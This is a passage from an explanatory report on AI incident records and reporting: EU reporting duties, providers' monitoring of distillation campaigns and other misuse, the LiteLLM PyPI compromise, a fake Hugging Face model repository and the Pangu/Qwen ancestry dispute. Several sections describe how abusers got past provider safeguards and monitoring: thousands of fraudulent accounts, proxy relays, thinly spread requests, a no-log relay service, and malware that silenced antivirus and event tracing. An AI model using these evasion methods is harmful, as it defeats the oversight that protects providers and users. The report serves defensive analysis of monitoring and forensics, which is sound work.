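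Companies used to disclose software vulnerabilities mainly by choice, according to *Get Ready* (2026) by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act has begun to replace this with legal duties. The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC Ireland. Manufacturers of software and connected hardware must now report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They do so through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

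Article 14 of the Act gives a manufacturer 24 hours after learning of the problem to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. These reports go first to a national incident response team. The team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries but may delay doing so in exceptional circumstances, according to European Commission guidance. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which could help them find a shared component.

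The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that these reporting rules cover products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. But the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and the Act doesn't require it to search its old products for problems. A company that sells a product containing a tampered model may never learn that it has something to report if it has no record of which model it used. Even if it finds the model, it might not have to report it as a vulnerability unless someone was exploiting it.

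Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to draw up an SBOM for each product and, according to Zhang and colleagues, keep it up to date. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components the product uses directly. A list that meets this minimum could omit the parent of a fine-tuned model, or a flawed library several layers down, as with Log4Shell. The G7's more detailed elements for AI remain voluntary.

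The EU AI Act has rules on logs and incidents, most of which cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically while they run. Providers, and the organisations that use the systems, must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most high-risk systems, the Act gives purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could plausibly comply without keeping every prompt, retrieved document and tool call.

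These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into other products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

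Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This duty will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules on which systems count as high-risk apply. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If someone plants a backdoor in a model but is caught before using it, that is an AI security incident but probably not a serious incident under the Act. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

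Most of these rules probably wouldn't apply to the shop with the customer-service assistant. It doesn't sell the assistant as a product, so the Cyber Resilience Act's duties would fall on the companies that sold it the software. Answering questions about parcels isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. The shop could keep no inventory and delete its logs every week without breaking either law, though other laws, such as those on personal data, would still apply.

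The 2021 US executive order on SBOMs covered only federal purchases, so it gave private companies no right to see a supplier's SBOM. A company that wants an inventory from its model provider has to ask for one in its contract.

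## What AI providers report from monitoring live traffic

Companies that sell access to AI models can watch for attacks across all their customers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of what they find. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has described involve distillation, in which developers collect a model's answers in bulk to train rival models.

Traffic records are especially important for tracing distillation, which weight comparisons can't detect. The provider's logs contain the questions and answers used in distillation, so they can reveal a link in the student model's lineage that its developer left out of the model card.

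### What distillation looks like in the logs

A single distillation request may look like any other. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a prompt that asks the company's model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many customers might send something similar. The distillation campaign stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of this prompt, all targeting the same narrow skill.

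Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. The table shows how thinly some of the labs spread their requests.

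| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

These averages are rough, because the labs probably didn't use every account every day. Even so, a limit on each account's requests would have done little against Moonshot or Xiaomi, since a programmer with a coding agent could easily make more than 13 requests a day. The provider has to link the accounts to detect the campaign.

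According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. This also made Moonshot's requests hard to recognise, because the questions came from real people and looked like ordinary use.

Providers also can't reliably identify adversarial distillation from the content of a request. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists common techniques, such as asking a model to explain its reasoning or to grade another model's answers, and says that each has harmless uses. A university team testing a model might send both kinds of request thousands of times.

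### What Anthropic did and how much got through

Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Investigators who know such a prompt can search for it across all accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the campaign this way, when the campaign started, or how long it took to notice.

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which had used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to avoid detection. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one at a time, and it can demand proof of identity from suspicious users. It has also made product changes, such as having Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for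 training.

Detection speed matters because a ban can't recover answers already collected. In a 2024 academic project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. At the peak rate of the 2026 campaign, Alibaba could have collected that many answers in about two and a half minutes. The comparison is loose because the 5,000 answers were carefully selected, but a detector that takes a week to notice a campaign of this size mainly helps stop later campaigns.

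Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. This is good evidence that monitoring can find a campaign in progress. But MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges in all, and Anthropic doesn't say how many came before the first alert.

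Google reported in February 2026 that it had recognised "in real time" a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model and had protected the model's internal reasoning. The campaign included an instruction to write the reasoning in the user's language, and the range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The total doesn't show how many prompts produced anything useful. Google attributed the extraction attempts it blocked in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

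### From accounts to a named company

Connecting accounts to one another is easier than showing who controls them. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used. In some cases, it also relied on what other companies saw on their own platforms. It said it used the metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek and match the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

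If the metadata is as described, the match is strong evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the metadata. The labs mostly reached Claude through proxy services that resell access to many customers, so an address or payment card may identify the reseller and not the lab. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic may therefore have misjudged how many of the 151 million exchanges belonged to Alibaba's campaign, even if it is right that Alibaba ran one.

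Some distillation leaves no direct link between the provider and the lab. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that passed other people's requests to Claude. Anthropic's logs would contain those exchanges but no record of the later sale. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic learned of the distillation.

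Logs also don't record what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 but doesn't explain how it knows. A lineage record for those models should list Claude as an alleged teacher and cite Anthropic as the source of the claim.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international brand) had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

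The agencies also said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness does not mean the government directed the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies present no direct evidence that it did.

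The advisory supports Anthropic's account but is not entirely independent of it. The agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks, and their example of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours had already appeared in Anthropic's February post. The agencies may also have intelligence that they can't publish.

At least one of the agencies' lists contains a mistake. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but those two came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may just have given the wrong end date, but the mistake is still a reason not to rely on the advisory alone for which models were trained on another model's outputs.

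The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions used far more than one person would need. They also want providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since each sees only part of a campaign. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't say who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

Their most contentious recommendation is that providers secretly give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. The Next Web objects that every false positive would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. Customers who are wrongly banned can complain, which gives the provider some chance of discovering its mistake. Secretly degrading answers would remove that check and make the false-positive rate harder to measure.

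### The dispute over what distillation explains

The Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations the next day. A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carried a Reuters investigation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, and using stolen payment cards or access keys is illegal. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’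 distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits over the material used to train their own models.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found evidence independent of the providers that Chinese researchers had openly described training on answers from American models. Alibaba researchers, for instance, wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers confirm that Alibaba used the technique, but not that it ran the covert campaign against Claude a year later.

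A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Traffic records can't settle this because they show how many answers were taken, but not how much those answers improved the models. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the answers, which only the developers could do with the actual data.

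### Cases that began with other signals

Some investigations start with a single blocked request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators looked further because the application named a military research institute, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

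They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform reached Claude through a service that kept no record of users' messages, but the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts to build the software and described their customers in those conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through the service that kept no records. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running before the blocked request.

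OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company, with outside assistance, found and banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wanted help with phishing and scripts. The accounts' activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. At least one user had registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An outside investigator who had the address could check that kind of link.

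Some users also reveal their own methods to the provider. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running a covert influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that described how they tried to avoid exposure.

A network of more than 20 dating apps was harder to spot from its conversations. Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation, because the instructions read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. A classifier checking one conversation at a time would have found little to flag. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts like these through its general checks for account abuse, but doesn't say how it first noticed this network.

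### How far the reports can be trusted

These cases show that monitoring sometimes catches serious attacks in live services, but not how often, because providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases are notable and novel examples, not typical misuse. Monitoring may not have found all of them, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among its sources of leads. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, but this analysis covers only people it had caught.

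Providers may not notice their own failures for a long time. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to a blogger's reading in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers also divide their work among several companies' models and ordinary websites, so one provider may find only a part that looks harmless. The policy researcher Helen Toner told a US Senate committee in April that the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had met with "mixed success", and she stressed the trade-off with easy access (Toner, 2026).

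The publishers also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. It was also planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September report, as the broadcaster WDBO noted. Both facts are reasons to want figures that outsiders could use to judge the monitoring. They don't make the accusations false, and admitting that fraudsters opened thousands of accounts is unflattering.

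| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Total alerts, and the share that investigators confirmed | How much of the reviewers' time goes on false alarms |
| Bans reversed after an appeal | How often the provider punishes ordinary customers |
| Time from the first harmful request to the first alert, and from the alert to the ban | How much an attacker can do before anyone stops it |
| Share of planted test campaigns that monitoring caught | How much it misses |

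Anthropic's February post and the distillation section of its September report contain none of these figures. The closest measurement is the flagging rate given earlier for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but that rate does not measure distillation.

The number of accounts a provider bans doesn't measure the share of distilling accounts it catches. If one provider bans 5,000 of 5,500 distilling accounts and another bans 5,000 of 50,000, both could report 5,000 bans, but the first has caught 91% and the second 10%.

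Providers could use the tips they already receive to estimate how many abusive accounts their monitoring misses. Suppose outside partners report 100 accounts that turn out to be abusive, and the provider's monitoring had already flagged 40 of them. Monitoring would appear to catch about 40% of abusive accounts. If it had correctly flagged 400 in total, there would be about 1,000 abusive accounts, and monitoring would have missed about 600. The estimate would be too optimistic if partners and monitoring tend to find the same conspicuous attackers, but customers would still learn more from it than from a list of successes.

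## Case reports of a poisoned package, a fake model repository and a disputed ancestry

AI providers report on attacks they see across many customers. Case reports follow one incident closely, sometimes minute by minute, and can show how a record helped investigators or misled them. They can't show how often either happens, because people write up only the incidents they notice. For example, people noticed the attack on LiteLLM quickly because the attackers' program had a bug.

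### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions that stole passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that ran them.

The attackers, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, had compromised the security scanner Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their automated builds, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies Trivy as the probable origin of the attack.

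| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, 17:43 | Attackers start replacing versions of Trivy with malicious ones |
| 24 March, 10:39 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 appears on PyPI |
| 10:52 | LiteLLM 1.82.8 appears |
| 10:58 | A laptop at the company FutureSearch downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | An engineer forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | The engineer finds the malware |
| 11:58 | The engineer confirms that PyPI still offers the package and reports it |
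| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines both versions |
| 31 March | Mercor, a supplier of AI training data, confirms that the attack affected it |

#### How an engineer found the malware

According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the engineer wasn't looking for an attack. Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM contained a file that ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The malware in the file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. If the attackers had avoided this mistake, they might have gone on collecting credentials for much longer.

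The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate. It first concluded that the strange commands were normal activity by tools like itself and then blamed an update to the Cursor code editor. It found the malicious file 27 minutes into the investigation, after the engineer asked it several times to keep looking.

According to Cursor's log, the file arrived at 10:58, when one of the editor's plugins downloaded LiteLLM as a dependency. FutureSearch's own code on the same laptop used an older, safe version, 1.70.4. An AIBOM for that code would have correctly listed 1.70.4, so searching it for the malicious version would not have identified the infected laptop.

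A hash check might not have helped either, because the package's own manifest listed the malicious file with its correct hash. A better clue was that neither malicious version had a matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page.

#### How long the malicious versions were available

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up analysis, put the exposure at 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25, and counted 46,996 downloads in that time. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. Both figures are too short, because a FutureSearch engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI at 11:58.

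PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total of 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. It also puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, which matches the time the engineer reported the package. This report therefore uses PyPI's figures, which imply that about 60% of the downloads came after 11:25.

The number of compromised machines is unknown. One build system may download the same package many times, and the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that contained it.

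#### What the 88% figure means

FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. When a developer installs one of these, the installer chooses a version of LiteLLM that meets the package's requirements, usually the newest. The requirements of 2,054 packages (88%) allowed a malicious version.

| Requirement for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
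| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range that ended earlier | 74 | No |
| One fixed, safe version | 209 | No |

The share of installs at risk was lower because many developers use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package so that later installs use the same ones. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version. But FutureSearch didn't count packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, so more than 2,054 packages could have brought in the malware.

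The table also shows why it matters how a company makes its AIBOM. If the list is drawn from a package's stated requirements, the entry might be only "LiteLLM 1.80 or later", and an investigator can't tell from that whether a malicious version was ever present. The company needs a list made from the lock file or the installed software to determine that.

#### Whether an inventory would have answered faster

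An inventory probably would have been faster for software that stays installed. A company with a current AIBOM for every server could have searched for litellm 1.82.8 within minutes of FutureSearch's warning at 12:02, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026). It would have had to search again at 12:30, when FutureSearch added version 1.82.7 to the warning.

Automated build systems often create a machine for one job, install the packages it needs and delete it minutes later, so many affected machines never appear in an inventory. The thieves still have any credentials that were on them. A company that checks only its current software would also miss a server that ran version 1.82.8 on 24 March but has since been upgraded to a clean one.

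LiteLLM therefore published scripts, contributed by users, that search the logs of build jobs on GitHub and GitLab for the malicious version numbers. These logs are a kind of telemetry, and for short-lived machines they may be the only evidence. But the scripts can miss infections in several ways:

- By default, they check jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. PyPI's quarantine came about 27 minutes later.
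- They skip any log that someone has deleted or that they lack permission to read, without a warning. A missing log therefore looks the same as a clean one.
- They don't recognise `litellm==1.82.8`, the usual way to write a fixed version in Python, although they do recognise the form in the package's file name.

A company that ran a script and got "No matches found" would have had some reassurance, but not proof.

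An inventory might have helped LiteLLM's own developers most. If they had kept a list of their build tools and learned in time that Trivy was compromised, they could have replaced their PyPI credentials before 24 March. However, an ordinary SBOM or AIBOM for LiteLLM would have left Trivy out, because the scanner isn't part of the finished library. Lineage records would have helped no one, because the attackers didn't alter a model.

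#### How Mercor learned that the attack had affected it

Mercor recruits experts to help train AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that Mercor was the first organisation to confirm it was a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Mercor confirmed this a week after the attack on LiteLLM, when the hacking group Lapsus$ was already claiming to have about 4 terabytes of its data. TechInformed reported that Mercor's spokesperson declined to say whether the incident was connected to Lapsus$'s claim.

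Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) begins its account with LiteLLM's disclosure in late March. This suggests that Mercor learned of the problem from LiteLLM's announcement or the thieves' claims, not from its own monitoring. The notice describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy but not LiteLLM. This may be a slip, but an investigator would want to know which of the two had run on Mercor's machines.

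With an inventory, Mercor could have quickly learned that it used LiteLLM, but not what the thieves took. Lapsus$ reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network, so evidence of the later theft would have been in access logs. On 25 June, Mercor announced that its investigation had found that the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts (Mercor, 2026).

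A faster first answer could still have helped. Hartman cites the security firm Wiz, which found that TeamPCP started exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of confirming that stolen credentials worked. A company that replaced its credentials on the day of the warning might have shut the thieves out before they reached any data.

Mercor's customers were in a weaker position because LiteLLM ran on Mercor's machines. It wouldn't have appeared in the customers' own inventories, so they had to rely on Mercor to tell them. Fortune (2026) described unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

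#### Whether the exposure began earlier

In August 2026, the security firm CloudSEK published a list of organisations whose data appeared in files stolen during the campaign. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* presented the list as a count of organisations affected by the LiteLLM attack. CloudSEK warned that the figures describe possible exposure and don't prove that the attackers succeeded against every organisation listed.

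SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) then examined records for 2,188 of the organisations. For 2,085 of them, or 95%, the thieves had collected data before 24 March, when the malicious versions of LiteLLM first appeared. The earliest record dates from 18:05 on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy.

The campaign therefore began earlier, but there is no sign that the poisoning of LiteLLM did. LiteLLM (2026) checked its last 20 versions and found no malware, and an outside firm reviewed the work. Most of the listed organisations probably lost their credentials through Trivy. At most 103 of the 2,188 could have lost them through LiteLLM first. However, the list's data comes largely from build systems, so it may leave out many laptops and servers. SecurityWeek later added SOCRadar's finding to its article.

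This correction matters to anyone who searched only for LiteLLM, because a company with a perfect inventory of its AI systems could have found no trace of the library and still been among the 95%.

Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, claims that most of the organisations didn't know about the theft until CloudSEK published its list, but offers no survey or other evidence. Kurmi's employer, StepSecurity, sells the inventory and monitoring tools that the article recommends. If the claim is true, it suggests that companies' own records rarely reveal such a theft, but it can't be used as a measurement.

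### Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026

The LiteLLM attackers poisoned a genuine package. Attackers can also imitate a genuine model. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. Its model card was almost identical to the one for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, and it linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The security firm HiddenLayer found that the repository installed password-stealing software (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

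The campaign had started on 24 April, when an account called anthfu uploaded six repositories whose names suggested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other models. All contained a script much like the one that HiddenLayer later found in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI repository. By 7 May, the fake was the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

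The copied model card differed from OpenAI's mainly in telling users to run a file from the repository. The file first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. A function with a name suggesting an integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change the command without touching the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots.

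#### Why downloads are not infections

HiddenLayer believes the download count was almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two predictable patterns, for example a first name, a surname and three digits. Whoever created those accounts could also have used software to download the files repeatedly.

Even a genuine download did no harm unless the user ran the script on Windows. The attack failed silently on Linux and macOS.

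Suppose that half of the human downloaders had Windows and a quarter of those ran the script. There would be about 300 infections if bots made 99% of the downloads, and about 15,000 if bots made half of them. These percentages are invented, and the download count doesn't show which result is closer to the truth. HiddenLayer doesn't identify any victims.

#### What the records would have shown

An AIBOM generator that takes its information from the model card, as the OWASP tool does, would have copied the false description into the AIBOM. The result might have looked as complete as an AIBOM for OpenAI's real model, and anyone who read the description would have thought the model came from OpenAI.

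The same AIBOM would have contained one accurate and useful detail, the repository's name. After HiddenLayer's warning, a company could have searched its AIBOMs for "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" and found any system that used it. That search would have missed people who tried the model on their own laptops, since few of them would have made an AIBOM first.

HiddenLayer also published hashes of the malicious files, but the script in the anthfu repositories had a different hash from the one in the fake OpenAI repository. HiddenLayer linked the two scripts because both fetched their commands from the same web address. Some of the suspicious accounts that had liked the fake repository also followed anthfu. An AIBOM might not contain either hash, because the hash in a model's entry often covers only the weights.

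An ancestry test could have given false reassurance about the fake repository. If the repository included OpenAI's real weights, the test would have correctly reported a match, but it would not have examined the script stored with them.

Monitoring the user's machine would have offered a better chance of noticing the attack. The script opened a hidden command window, downloaded a program and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore it. But the program tried to turn off Windows' event tracing, and after about two seconds the attackers' software deleted the scheduled task that had launched it. An investigator might later find little on the machine, but logs kept elsewhere on the company's network could still show the connections to the text-sharing site and the attackers' servers.

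A scanner that traces system calls, like ModelShield, could easily have missed the attack, because ModelShield loads model files on Linux and the attack depended on a user running a separate script on Windows. If a scanner had run the script on Linux, it could have recorded the connection to the text-sharing site and a failed attempt to start a Windows program.

HiddenLayer sells tools for finding malicious models, so it has an interest in publicising cases like this. It published hashes and addresses that let other researchers check much of its account. But it doesn't explain how it first noticed the repository or credit its AIBOM or Model Genealogy features with any part of the discovery, so the case isn't evidence that those features work.

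### Pangu and Qwen, July 2025

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model raised the question of how similar two models have to be before one probably came from the other. The dispute didn't involve an attack, but investigators would face the same question after an attack on any popular base model.

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as an open-source model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub that reported an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The next day, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

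#### What a correlation of 0.927 means

HonestAGI compared the standard deviations of the two models' attention weights across layers, one of the ancestry signals described earlier. The correlation was 0.927.

The score of 0.927 has to be compared with the scores of unrelated models, which are usually between 0.3 and 0.7. A score of 0.6 would be striking in many other fields but is ordinary here, and if unrelated pairs often reached 0.95, a score of 0.927 would not be evidence of copying. The score was well above the unrelated range and just inside the range for derived models, which started at about 0.9. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the number for days before anyone made this comparison.

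The comparison strengthens the accusation but doesn't prove it. The ranges come from the accusers' own analysis, and their reliability depends on which models the accusers selected. Rare high scores among unrelated models are especially hard to rule out. If 1% of unrelated pairs scored above 0.927, someone who compared a new model with 100 others would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one such match, even if the new model's developer had copied nothing.

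The measure also doesn't capture individual weights. Two models could have the same spread of weights in every layer even if the weights themselves were completely different. Comparing the attention weights directly would be more convincing, provided that the matrices have the same shape and nobody has rearranged them.

#### Where the dispute stands

Huawei pointed to its innovations in the model's design, which its researchers had described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The model uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each piece of text. The researchers divided these experts into groups to share the work more evenly among processors. This could be a real advance and still not answer the accusation, because a developer can build a new design around attention weights copied from another model.

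Records made during training would be better evidence. Huawei could publish the model's random starting weights and the intermediate copies it saved, ideally signed and dated at the time. If the earliest copies did not resemble Qwen, the accusation would be hard to sustain. An AIBOM that listed no parent would only repeat Huawei's denial, even with a valid signature. Logs from the finished model would add little, since they record what it did after training.

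The dispute remains unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir noted in July 2026 that it had played out in the international press without any neutral party able to repeat the calculations. They point out that questions about a model's ancestry come up often, yet there is no standard procedure for answering them. In June 2024, for instance, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had copied substantially from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, but only because people with the right skills took the time to look.

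If someone found a backdoor in Qwen 2.5 14B, a company that used Pangu Pro MoE should test that model for the same trigger without waiting for the dispute over its ancestry to be settled. The evidence is strong enough to justify a test, which takes little effort even if it proves unnecessary, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied the model.

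## Investigating after the fact, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An engineer found the LiteLLM malware 42 minutes after downloading it, but investigators who arrive weeks after an incident may find some of the evidence gone and the rest held by another company. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a way to investigate AI systems under these conditions. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the method on a collection of real cases.

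### Four phases and three levels of access

In the collection phase, investigators find and copy evidence such as logs, prompts and weights. In preservation, they make sure they can later prove that nobody has altered the copies, usually by hashing each file and recording everyone who handles it. In analysis, they work out what happened and why. They should consider whether there was an attack at all, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still give harmful answers. In reporting, they explain their findings to managers, a regulator or a court, and say how confident they are.

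What investigators can achieve in each phase depends on what they can get access to.

| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence within reach | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | The model's provider | Weights, training data, training records, logs | A cause, with high confidence |
| Grey box | The company that deploys the model | Prompts, logs, retrieval store, tool calls, configuration | A partial reconstruction and a probable cause, with medium confidence |
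| Black box | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs and timing | A pattern of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

Real investigators often have access to some materials but not others. If the shop runs a downloaded model, for example, it has the weights but not the training data. The confidence levels are also judgements, not measurements. A log showing that a refund went through without the required approval may be stronger evidence than a statistical finding about the training data.

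Investigators with only black-box access to a suspect model may train a substitute to imitate it and experiment on the substitute, but there is no established way to calculate how far the results apply to the original. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents that produced an output. The version name in an ordinary log is weaker evidence because outsiders have to take the provider's word for it.

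### Which evidence disappears first

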